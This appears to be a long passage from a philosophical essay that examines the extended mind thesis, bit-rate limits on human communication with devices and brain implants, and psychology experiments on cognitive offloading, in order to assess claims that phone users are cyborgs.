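Gertler holds that only what is currently going on in someone's mind is mental in the full sense, and that a stored memory counts only because it can enter or shape such thoughts. Her solution would exclude the phone from the mind, but it would also exclude nearly everything Inga knows while she is thinking about lunch. Clark objects that a similar proposal would shrink a person to a bundle of control processes. Most people would probably want to exclude the notebook from the mind but keep their memories in it, so they need some other way to tell the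 two apart.

One objection is that human memory behaves differently from a stored record. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, attributes this argument to Rupert and to Adams and Aizawa. People given a list to learn remember the beginning and the end better than the middle. They remember pairs of items better if they made up the connection between them, and pairs they learned earlier can interfere with new ones. A list in a notebook shows none of these effects, and the eleventh entry in a contacts list is as easy to retrieve as the first.

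Wheeler defends Clark well by pointing out that the parity principle does not require an outside process to work like a human brain, and that a creature that remembered the middles of lists perfectly would still have a memory. Clark adds that even human memories vary. For example, someone who has learned a Latin text by heart without understanding it may have to recite five lines to get to the sixth. He looks instead at whether people generally trust the stored information and whether it guides their reasoning and choices in roughly the usual ways.

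Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, describes an impasse over how finely to compare what inner and outer processes do. A coarse comparison makes Otto and Inga alike, and a fine one makes them different. Wheeler wants a theory of what counts as cognition to settle the matter, but Clark prefers to rely on people's ordinary sense of it. This is risky for Clark because Wheeler suspects that most people take thinking to happen inside the skin. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, likewise argues that the standard objections all come down to the lack of an agreed criterion for what is cognitive.

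The choice between the coarse comparison and the finer one may best depend on what the answer is for. The coarse comparison is fine for explaining why Otto went to 53rd Street. But someone who wants to know what happens when a phone runs out of battery, or when its owner syncs it with the wrong account and loses 200 numbers, needs to treat the person and the device separately. Embedded cognition does that from the start. It is also consistent with everything that is plainly true about phones, including that many owners would be lost without them. On balance, this objection weakens the cyborg claim more than the pencil objection does, because it means that calling the phone "part of the mind" explains little that "used by the mind" does not.

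### The phone book, the demon and the shared calendar

If a phone's contacts list is part of its owner's mind, many other things may have to count as part of it too. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* describes it as the problem of everything we are in causal contact with becoming part of the mind.

Record and Miller quote Rupert's example of a directory assistance operator. Otto can always reach her, calls her whenever he needs a number, and believes whatever number she gives him. By the first three conditions, Otto seems to know everybody's phone number, including the numbers of people he has never heard of. Only the fourth condition, past endorsement, rules this out, and Clark drops it from his list in *Memento's Revenge*. There he excludes Google on a mobile phone because people don't automatically trust the results.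 This again raises the problem that gullible users' minds would extend further than careful users' minds.

Keeping the fourth condition avoids this problem, but applied strictly, the condition would also exclude many ordinary beliefs that people never consciously endorsed, such as which side of the corridor the kitchen is on. Applying it only to things outside the head would avoid excluding those beliefs, but the parity principle was supposed to prevent that kind of double standard.

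Even past endorsement may not be enough. Gertler imagines Elsa, who once found some of her beliefs unpleasant and willingly gave control of her thoughts to a demon she thought was virtuous. The demon is always available, and she receives the beliefs it gives her without effort and cannot help accepting them. Because she agreed to this in advance, one could say that she endorsed all of them. But when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the answer seems to be yes. One could reply that Elsa must endorse each belief separately, as Otto did when he wrote his entries. By that standard, neither agreeing to an app's terms of service nor trusting Google in general would count as endorsement.

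Bloat can also make minds overlap. In another of Gertler's examples, Otto shares one notebook with his twin, Ingo, who has the same illness, and each trusts the other's entries as his own. Many couples share a phone calendar in the same way. If the calendar is part of both minds, a wife who deletes Thursday's dentist appointment has removed one of her husband's beliefs. Gertler finds this troubling because people are supposed to have special access to their own minds. Clark replies that this special access may only be a fact about how brains happen to work. If scientists found a way for someone else to look into your memories occasionally, he argues, they would still be yours.

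Clark is probably right that a belief need not be private. But the calendar can also be described in a much more ordinary way, as one record that two people keep and look at. Similarly, Record and Miller suggest that someone who wants to keep the usual meanings of "belief" and "memory" could say that the directory operator gives Otto a new faculty for perceiving phone numbers. This description fits web search well. A woman with a telescope can see how Saturn's rings look on any clear night, but nobody thinks she knows how they look tonight before she checks.

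Someone worried about bloat can still include the contacts list, because the owner saved each number in it. But search, maps and chatbot answers are hard to include without including far too much, and the phone's most impressive powers, which Musk calls superpowers, are mostly of this kind.

### A driver's duty to check

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, has argued that information outside the body sits in a shared and often contested space, where others can tamper with it. A rival can plant a false trail more easily than a false memory. Animals and people therefore check what they perceive in ways they don't check signals inside their own bodies. Clark answers that people often don't bother to check. Experiments on change blindness show that viewers can miss large alterations to a scene while attending to something else. He takes this to mean that the brain treats the scene as a dependable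 outside store. But he concedes that Otto's notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if Otto began to suspect someone of altering it.

Record and Miller think this concession is a mistake, because a doubtful memory is still a memory. If a man isn't sure whether he locked the door, his memory of locking it is still part of his mind before he goes back to check. Clark thinks people rarely have such doubts about outside information, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Record and Miller reply that drivers commonly doubt their phone's GPS, and often have a duty to.

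Record and Miller draw on a 2012 study by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier of the everyday troubles of GPS drivers. People enter the wrong destination, the instructions come too late for the right lane, or the map doesn't show last week's roadworks. A skilled driver looks over the route before setting off, compares the instructions with the road signs, and ignores the voice while she stops for petrol. Record and Miller accept that a driver can trust the app automatically and still monitor it, for example by glancing down to see that the screen is on. But comparing an instruction with a sign is active checking, which is incompatible with automatic trust. They also argue that the duty to check grows with the stakes, which are high in a car. Clark's standard would thus admit the app only for drivers who follow it without checking, such as those who end up in the flooded road.

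In 2015 Clark answered a similar criticism by arguing that much checking happens without awareness. In his view, the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources are and weights them accordingly, so a person can be responsible without consciously inspecting anything. In *New humans?*, Carter, Clark and Palermos are also optimistic that people who extend their minds with technology can be justified in their beliefs. Record and Miller don't think unconscious checking is enough. A driver whose app sends her the wrong way up a valley may need to work out what has gone wrong, and she can't do that from a vague feeling of unease. Airline crews read checklists aloud for a similar reason, to stop a familiar routine from becoming automatic.

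Clark has a better reply, which Record and Miller mention themselves. He could say that a doubted notebook remains part of Otto's mind, just as a doubted memory does, so long as Otto trusts the notebook in general. This would bring the theory back into line with the parity principle. But Clark also uses distrust to exclude Google from the mind. If he relaxes the trust condition to include the map app, he has to rely more on the condition that the information was endorsed in the past, which the app fails for any new route.

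Record and Miller think their objection applies to most devices that might extend a mind, but it seems much weaker for phone contacts. A person who rings her brother rarely has reason to check the number first, and is not irresponsible if she doesn't. The objection is stronger against map apps, and improving them may weaken the case that they extend the mind. To protect drivers' memory, attention and independence, Gillett and Heersmink (2019) propose redesigning GPS devices to point out features of the surroundings at important turnings and to encourage "cognitive diligence", the habit of carefully evaluating a source. Such a device would benefit its users partly by discouraging the automatic trust that Clark requires.

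### A matter of degree

Many philosophers no longer try to sort every device into "part of the mind" or "only a tool". Sterelny's 2010 paper *Minds: extended or scaffolded?* treats extended minds as a limiting case of scaffolding, which is outside support that helps or shapes thinking without being part of the mind. Sterelny does not say that the extended mind thesis is false, but he thinks only a few tools are personal, trusted and well fitted enough to one user to come close to what Clark and Chalmers describe. Libraries, maps and teachers serve many people at once, and they matter enormously without being part of anybody's mind. Sterelny compares them to cooking, which does some of the work of digestion even though the saucepan is not part of the gut.

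Richard Heersmink's version, proposed in 2015, uses several dimensions along which a person and a device can be more or less integrated. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) summarise them in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. They include how information flows between the two, how reliable and lasting the connection is, how far the user trusts the device, how easily she uses it and understands what it provides, how closely it is tailored to her, and how much using it changes her. No dimension sets a minimum that a device must meet, and a device can do well on one and badly on another.

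Phones show why this is useful. A handset is barely tailored to its owner, but the data on it is personal to her, and if she loses the phone she can restore that data to a new one the same day. A social media feed did badly on the four conditions but does quite well on several of Heersmink's dimensions. Each user sees a different feed, her clicks change what comes next, and using it takes almost no effort. But she distrusts much of what it shows her. So a person can be closely integrated with a system that contains none of her beliefs, and Altman's worry may require only the close integration.

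This supports the view that merger is a matter of degree. It gives people who hold that view something definite to compare, and it allows for the fact that an accountant who has used the same spreadsheet for ten years is more closely integrated with it than someone who opened it this morning. It also explains why the argument over Otto has lasted so long. If he is near the far end of several scales, people who agree about everything he does can still disagree about whether he has merged with his notebook.

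The claim that phone users are already cyborgs, however, requires them to have crossed some line, and on Heersmink's account there may be no single line to cross. Fodor points out, against Clark, that a person can go from poor to rich by small steps without every poor person being rich. In the same way, a continuous scale from pencil to implant wouldn't show that phone users are near the implant end, and they might be much closer to the pencil. The scale also wouldn't show that an implant is just more of the same, because many small steps can add up to a very large difference.

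### The colleague who finishes your sentence

Generative AI raises a problem for both sides, because "tool" and "extension" both suggest that the person does the creating. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo begin with someone talking with a colleague at a conference, who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. The colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker repeats it, because it is exactly what they meant. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo then imagine AI systems that are trained on everything their user has written and make suggestions like this all the time.

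Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term midtended cognition, from "intended" and "extended", for cases where a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. Pencils and notebooks, by contrast, contribute no words of their own. Although the AI behaves rather like a colleague, they don't want to call the exchange social, because they hold that such systems lack real understanding and purposes of their own.

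They also show why effortless use is a poor sign that a device belongs to its user. A smart tennis racket that adjusted your stroke as you swung might feel completely natural, as if you had simply become a better player. Yet it would be anticipating you and changing what you do, faster than you could follow. The less you notice an ordinary racket, the more the shot is yours, but that may not be true of this one.

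The most useful part of the proposal is a scale of depth, which measures how finely the contributions of person and machine interlock. At the shallow end, they exchange finished things, such as a request and a picture. Further down they exchange sentences, then words, then letters or movements, and at the deepest level the machine exchanges signals with the brain. Midtended cognition lies in the middle. Asking a chatbot for an email is too shallow to count as midtended, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class it as a kind of conversation. Accepting or rejecting suggestions word by word while writing comes much closer.

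By this measure, a brain implant doesn't guarantee a deep connection. In Neuralink's demonstration with Grok, the signals come from the man's neurons, but he still gives the AI agent a complete instruction and gets back a complete result, much as he would by typing. A novelist using autocomplete on an old laptop could be working more closely with an AI than this man is.

The definition is still open to the coupling objection. It requires the machine's contributions to be part of the person's creative process, and Adams and Aizawa would dispute that they can be. They could say that "abstruse" came from the colleague, and that you then adopted it. A sense of authorship is also an unreliable test, because someone who accepts every suggestion may still feel like the author after she has stopped deciding anything. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out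 of laziness, or from fear that their own work is worse than the machine's.

### Theft, assault and search warrants

Chalmers suggests that taking someone's phone may be closer to assault than to theft. He and Clark made a similar point near the end of their 1998 paper, where they wrote that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos develop the idea in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016), arguing that, to the extent that minds extend into devices, the law should widen its definition of personal assault to cover intentional harm to a device that someone has properly integrated into their thinking.

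Their conclusion is conditional, so anyone who prefers embedded cognition can reject it. But the moral intuition behind it doesn't depend on the extended mind. Stealing a wheelchair is much worse than stealing a bicycle of the same price because of what its owner can no longer do, whether or not the wheelchair is part of her body. Stealing Otto's only notebook does him terrible harm for the same reason, whereas losing an ordinary phone with a recent backup mostly causes expense and irritation. The seriousness of the theft seems to depend on how much the victim relies on the object and how easily she can replace it. The law could consider both without deciding where the mind ends.

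In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Police had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, arrested him, and searched his phone, where they found material linking him to a gang shooting. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy", which sounds almost as if he agreed with Clark.

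The Court decided the case on other grounds. American police may normally search people they arrest, and the things in their pockets, without a warrant, because the person might have a weapon or destroy evidence. Roberts reasoned that data on a phone can't hurt an officer, and that once police have the phone, its owner can no longer delete anything from it. If they fear that someone will wipe it remotely, they can switch it off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. He weighed these police interests against the owner's privacy. A phone can hold years of messages, photographs and location records, so searching it may reveal more than searching a house. The Court still allowed searches without a warrant in emergencies.

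This reasoning treats the phone as a container that holds an extraordinary amount. A diary or a locked filing cabinet deserves protection for similar reasons. The joke about the Martian depends on his being mistaken. Classifying the phone as part of Riley might not have helped him, since his arrest already allowed the police to search his person.

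## Measurements of how fast people and machines exchange information

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have measured how fast people handle information, and their results suggest that people have little more to send to their devices than their thumbs can carry. Musk assumes they have far more when he complains about the "tiny straw" between people and their devices. If he is right, an implant that bypassed the thumbs would let people send much more than they do now.

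### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, a good question halves the possibilities that remain, so 20 answers can single out one thing among 2^20, or about a million. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. When some options are likelier than others, the average number of bits is lower, because an expected answer gives little information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, computed this average by multiplying each option's probability *p* by log₂ *p*, adding up the results and reversing the sign. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, the rate is the uncertainty before a message arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, divided by the time taken.

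A letter picked at random from the 26 in the alphabet would carry about 4.7 bits of information. Letters in English text carry much less because context makes most of them easier to guess. For example, "u" almost always follows "q". In 1951 Shannon estimated that an average character of English carries roughly 1 bit.

Psychologists soon applied the theory to people. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice in 1952 and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. Each extra bit took the same extra time, so people processed information at a constant rate however many options they had. Fitts then calculated a similar rate for aimed movements. He expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, with more bits for a small or distant target, and divided by the time the movement took.

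### Thumbs, keyboards and voices

Someone who types on a phone with two thumbs at 36 words a minute enters 180 characters a minute, or 3 a second, counting five characters to a word. At 1 bit per character, the phone receives about 3 bits a second.

A full keyboard is slightly faster for most people. In 2018 Dhakal and colleagues analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). That is a little over 4 bits a second by the same arithmetic. So the change from ten fingers to two thumbs, which Musk regards as a step backwards, slows an average typist by about 1 bit a second.

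A small fraction of the volunteers reached 120 words a minute. Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024) that people typing at this speed produce 10 bits a second. They put English narration, at a recommended 160 words a minute, at 13 bits a second. But they also list 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, from a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues.

The most likely reason for the gap between 13 and 39 is that the calculations account for different amounts of context. Shannon's 1 bit per character assumes a reader who uses everything that came before, including the meaning of the sentence. A calculation based only on the previous syllable, for example, counts as new information much that the listener has already guessed. People also often talk faster than an instructional narrator. Both figures can be right by their own definitions, but comparing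 39 bits for speech with 3 for thumbs would wrongly suggest that the voice is 13 times as fast. With Shannon's estimate used for both, it is a little over four times as fast.

That is a real gain, and it doesn't require surgery. A healthy person who finds thumb typing too slow can dictate to a phone. Many people still type, on trains and in meetings for instance, which suggests that speed is often not what they care about most.

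### Musk's own numbers

Musk's figure of ten bits a second for someone typing on a phone is about three times too high for ordinary English. It would be more accurate if the person were typing random letters.

Musk made a different claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that a person's output, averaged over 24 hours, is less than one bit per second, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. But a token, the unit of text that a language model processes, is often a whole word, and a word carries more than one bit. At five bits a word, 86,400 bits is only 17,280 words, which a narrator would read in 108 minutes. At Coupé's rate for speech, a person would convey that many bits in 37 minutes. Musk's figure is therefore about right for someone who communicates little that day,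 but too low for someone who talks for hours, such as a teacher.

The daily average is a very poor measure of the connection's capacity because it includes sleep, meals and every hour in which a person has nothing to tell anyone. Similarly, few people per hour pass through a front door over a whole day, but widening it would not bring more visitors.

Musk also gave Fridman targets for implants: 100 bits a second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. The first target is a safe upper limit on what people can do today, since a typist would have to write 1,200 words a minute to reach it. The megabit is much harder to make sense of. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised information at a champion's pace for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. A megabit connection could carry all of that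 in under nine hours.

In the same interview, Musk partly concedes the point, saying that compressing a thought into a few words may be helpful because it forces people to work out what matters. With a higher data rate, he says, they would probably become "far more verbose". He compares this to software, where a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. He still prefers the bigger computer. But if the extra bits are mostly padding, they do little to bring a person's thinking closer to a machine's.

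### A speed limit of ten bits a second

Musk could reply that typing and talking are slow because fingers and mouths are slow, and that the mind runs much faster. Zheng and Meister test this with tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds of a record 12.78-second solve looking at the cube. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, whereas turning should take far longer if their hands were what slowed them down.

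The cuber also has to memorise what he sees, so short-term memory may limit his speed. Memory competitions can test this, because they require people to retain things for minutes. The record holder in one event recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study, which is about 5 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10 bits a second, and very good Tetris players about 7.

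The figure of about 10 bits a second is a loose summary. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45. But this range is tiny compared with what the senses can take in. A single cone cell in the human eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain discards or compresses nearly all of it, and about 100 million bits arrive for every one that affects what a person does. This ratio compares the eye's capacity with what people actually use, and circuits in the retina already compress the signal at least tenfold, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

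Zheng and Meister use "Musk illusion" to mean the feeling that one's inner life is much richer than anything one can express. At 10 bits a second, a person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second. Because each is available, all of them seem to be happening at once, though the person will get to only one. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain, connected to a computer by an implant, would communicate at about 10 bits a second, and say that he "could just use a telephone".

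The limit seems to come from doing one thing at a time. A guest at a party can pick out any conversation in the room but can't follow two, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if people could have a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits a second each, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist named in the paper's acknowledgments, added that no amount of neural engineering may be able to get around the limit. Nobody knows what imposes it, so nobody can rule out that an implant could raise it. But Musk's forecast requires an implant to raise it a hundred-thousandfold, and he doesn't explain how one would.

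An implant could also help by shortening the delay between deciding and acting. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reports another of Musk's predictions from the Fridman interview. This one could come true without any increase in bandwidth, because a player whose signals skipped the arm might shoot first while making only as many choices per second as her opponent.

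### Balance, posture and experience

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. His is a good objection to the claim that the whole nervous system runs at 10 bits a second. It does little to help Musk, who wants to send ideas to a computer rather than the signals that keep a person upright.

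In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics estimates how much information it takes to describe human movement. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions, and updates them ten times a second. Choosing one of ten positions takes 3.32 bits, so describing a person's posture would require 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits a second.

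This calculation treats every position as equally likely and every joint as independent of the others, much like giving the typist 4.7 bits for every letter. But a walker's left knee is highly predictable from her right knee and from where both were a moment ago, so the true figure must be well below 465. The larger disagreement is about what to count. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who hits a key a little harder produces no extra information. Angle's number describes what a body can do. He concludes from it that our minds limit our bodies more than the reverse, although that conclusion does not help his company sell connections to the brain.

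Angle has a better case for fast implants. He argues that a device may need to record the brain in detail even to read decisions made at a low rate, just as a speed camera needs a high-resolution picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people value experiences that do not show up in their decisions. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog, so each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could get the same score by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the fun of throwing.

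The example is a fairly good answer to one of Zheng and Meister's recommendations. They suggest that most paralysed people, who can still hear and speak, could operate an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, without holes in the skull. Angle replies that people want to move their own arms, not give orders to a machine that moves for them. This is a strong reason to build implants that carry a lot of data for people who have lost movement or sight, but it doesn't give someone who can already throw a ball a reason to want one.

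Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measured rates come from people acting through their natural bodies, which leaves open the possibility of a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Zheng and Meister acknowledge a similar limit, saying that a rate would be hard even to define for dreaming. To compute one, a researcher has to compare what the person did with a correct answer, and a daydream has no correct answer. Whether a hidden fast stream exists is therefore still an open question, though so far the main reason to believe in it is that it feels as though there is one.

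Jiang is sceptical for a different reason, which is that people can do complicated things while making few choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Her spinal cord, cerebellum, sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube take care of the rest. Similarly, a few words in conversation can convey a great deal to an old friend, who already knows most of what they refer to. On this account, the system is supposed to run on a slow stream of choices, and a faster connection would not make people choose any faster.

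### The same brain with more channels

Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing species. A bonobo's eyes, ears and hands take in and send out information about as fast as ours do, but the human brain has a different architecture, including a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and circuits specialised for language. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," Serruya writes, just as adding USB ports to a computer does not change its processor. The essay responds to investors who expect consumer implants to make people cleverer. Serruya also argues that the timing of nerve cells and eye movements is part of how the whole body computes, not a blockage that better hardware can simply remove.

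The bonobo shows that wide channels are not enough to produce a human mind, but wider ones could still be useful to a mind that already has language. Musk could also reply that the AI at the other end of the connection would supply the extra architecture, so the brain would not need to.

But a machine can help a person a great deal while sending her very little information. A beginner using a chess program on her phone can beat a grandmaster. Each move consists of a starting square and a destination square, which is at most 12 bits, and she can read it off the screen in a second or so. The program's strength comes from the calculation it does before it displays the move, so connecting it directly to her brain would save her only the time it takes to read the screen.

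### Measured speeds of implants

Reported rates for brain-computer interfaces also depend on the method. When a user selects targets on a screen, a standard formula calculates the rate from the number of targets, the share of correct selections and the time per selection. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* gives an example with ten targets, four seconds per selection and no mistakes. Each selection conveys 3.32 bits, and dividing by four gives 0.83 bits a second. If the user got one selection in ten wrong, the formula would give about 0.63 bits a second, nearly a quarter less.

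Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 study by Willett and colleagues in which an implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. In a 2023 study, Willett and colleagues used implants to decode attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second before any deduction for errors. The 75 words a minute given with Neuralink's Grok demonstration would be about 6 bits a second. All three rates are slower than ordinary talking, but they may be life-changing for someone who cannot speak.

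For cursor control, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* relays a company figure of 9.51 bits a second, which one user reached on the 133rd day after his surgery. Musk told Fridman that the first patient had set a record with only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working. (The transcript has the record as "a bit per second", probably a mishearing of "eight bits per second".)

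The Neuralink figure is higher than those measured for a mouse, but they can't be compared directly because they were calculated differently. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 test, measured the mouse at 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second and Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery, at 0.3 to 0.5. These are throughput figures of the kind Fitts introduced, based on how hard each target is to reach. A rate based on the number of targets, like Neuralink's, can differ considerably from these even for the same hand on the same mouse. Finding out whether the implant is faster would require giving implant users and mouse users the same test.

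The largest number comes from Angle's company, Paradromics (2026), which claims an information transfer rate of more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company made this claim before its planned human study, and it refers to how much the hardware and decoding software can carry, not how much a patient has expressed.

| What was measured | Bits per second | Kind of evidence |
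|---|---|---|
| Thumb typing at 36 words a minute | 3 | Worked example, 1 bit per character |
| Average keyboard typing | 4 | Large volunteer sample, same arithmetic |
| English narration | 13 | Recommended pace, same arithmetic |
| Mouse | 4.8–6.4 | Laboratory test, pointing throughput |
| Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 | Same laboratory test |
| Handwriting implant | 1.5 | Published human result |
| Speech implant | 5 | Published human result, errors not deducted |
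| Neuralink cursor | 9.51 | Company figure for one user, relayed by a secondary site |
| Paradromics hardware | Over 200 | Company claim from before its planned human study |

Jiang explains how a device could carry 200 bits a second while its user communicates at 10. The capacity of the electrodes limits how much brain activity a computer can decode, and the user means to say only some of what is decoded. A word may be active in her language system because she is reading it, or because she has thought of it and decided against it. An implant that sent every such word would be fast, but it would also transmit words she had chosen not to say. Someone has to choose which words to send, and if the user does, her own pace again sets the limit. Prediction can help by letting her confirm the rest of a sentence all at once, as autocomplete already does on a phone. Jiang therefore expects real early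 gains and sharply diminishing ones afterwards.

In the same paper, Jiang considers transfer in the other direction, from computer to brain, which enthusiasts imagine as downloading a skill. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, but doubts that copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would make that person a pianist. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles and sense of touch, and developing that fit is much of what practice does. Jiang leaves open whether an implant might one day write facts directly into memory.

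### Lucy's slow memory

A very fast implant would not settle whether merging with a machine is a matter of speed. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers asked whether Inga's access to her memory is better than Otto's access to his notebook. They granted that it probably is, because her brain has a fast internal link and he has to turn pages. They then introduced Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a "low-grade link" to the rest of her mind because of unusual biology or some past misadventure. Lucy's thinking may be less efficient, they argued, but as long as she can retrieve the museum's address, she clearly believes that it is on 53rd Street.

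They would be more reluctant to say that Lucy believed the address if she had to struggle for it and often failed, or needed a psychotherapist to help her recover it. So the link has to make the information available when she needs it, and extra speed improves her thinking without changing what she believes. A phone's contacts list easily meets this standard, because a ten-digit number contains at most 33 bits and the phone's owner can read it off the screen in a second or two.

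Lucy helps the first half of Musk's argument, that people with phones are already cyborgs. Critics can't dismiss the phone merely because thumbs are slow, since Lucy's memory is slow as well and is still hers. (They can still object that her memory is inside her head and is hers for that reason, which is a separate dispute.)

Her case is a problem for the second half of the argument, which says that people need a much faster connection to merge with machines. If a slow link is enough to make a phone part of someone's mind, merging does not require a fast one. If merging does require a fast link, phone users have hardly begun to merge, and Musk loses the premise that makes an implant look like an upgrade. He can consistently reply that merger comes in degrees and that more bandwidth produces more of it. The measurements are then decisive, because they show how much an implant could add. For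 a healthy person, the realistic improvement is from about 3 bits a second with thumbs to perhaps 10 or 15, and dictation already provides most of that gain.

Musk's own figures also weaken his case for hurrying. He told Fridman that for an AI communicating at terabits a second, dealing with a human at a few bits a second would be "like talking to a tree". A terabit is a million megabits, so the AI would still be a million times faster than a person with the megabit implant he wants, and his comparison would presumably still apply.

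He also suggested to Fridman that people might contribute will to such a partnership. But expressing what one wants takes very few bits. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options. An instruction to shut down a power station is no longer than one to turn off a lamp, and a person can type either with two thumbs. Whether a far more capable AI would obey it depends on what the AI is built to do, and a faster connection would only deliver the instruction sooner.

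## Laboratory experiments on memory, search and attention

People have long written things down so that they don't have to remember them, and they now save a friend's number instead of learning it. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using an action or a device to reduce the mental work of a task. If merging with devices comes in degrees, people who can rely on a device should remember things, or judge themselves, differently from people who can't. Experimenters can measure that difference.

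### Forgetting what the computer will keep

The best-known experiments appeared in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one, 60 people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could from memory. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled about 30% of them, and those who expected it to save them recalled about 20%. Asking people to try to remember the statements made no significant difference.

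In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts" and "Items". People later named the right folder about half the time but recalled only about a quarter of the statements. The experimenters gave a hint for each folder, asking for instance where the ostrich statement was, but gave no hints for recalling the statements, so the difference may not mean that people remembered the statements' locations better than their content.

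Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded that we are "becoming symbiotic with our computer tools", which is close to saying that we are becoming cyborgs. One session at a keyboard can't show such a change, because that would take a comparison over years. The Psychologist also pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that people might have done the same if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. This is a good answer to headlines about Google changing our brains, but it doesn't count against Clark and Chalmers's argument, because their main example was a notebook.

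Another experiment from the same paper has fared much worse. It tested whether people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something. Participants answered a set of easy or hard questions, then pressed a key to show whether each word on a screen was red or blue, while remembering a six-digit number. People tend to be slower to report the colour of a word that is already on their mind, because the word distracts them. After hard questions, words like "Google" slowed participants down especially.

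In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They normally chose the first significant result in each paper, so they tested the coloured words and not the saved statements. The original effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.37. In the repeat, with 234 people, it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Researchers who bet on the outcome beforehand had put the chance of a successful replication at about even.

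Sparrow objected that the replication differed from her experiment. For example, the replicators gave people one number to remember for a whole series of words, whereas she had used a new number for each word. Sparrow and her co-authors had not answered requests for their materials, so the replicators had to work from the published description.

Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, met most of these objections. He gave people a new number each time, repeated no words, and replaced old names like Netscape and Altavista with newer ones like WhatsApp. He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the results of the 89 who were 44 or younger. Computer words slowed them by 71 milliseconds after easy questions and not at all after hard ones. That difference is the reverse of the one predicted, but it is well within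 the range of chance. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Hesselmann also found that the original paper was unclear about whether 46 or 69 people had taken part, and that its main analysis compared only two computer words, Google and Yahoo, with two other brand names, Target and Nike. Even a solid result would have done little for the cyborg claim, because thinking about something when you need it doesn't make it part of you.

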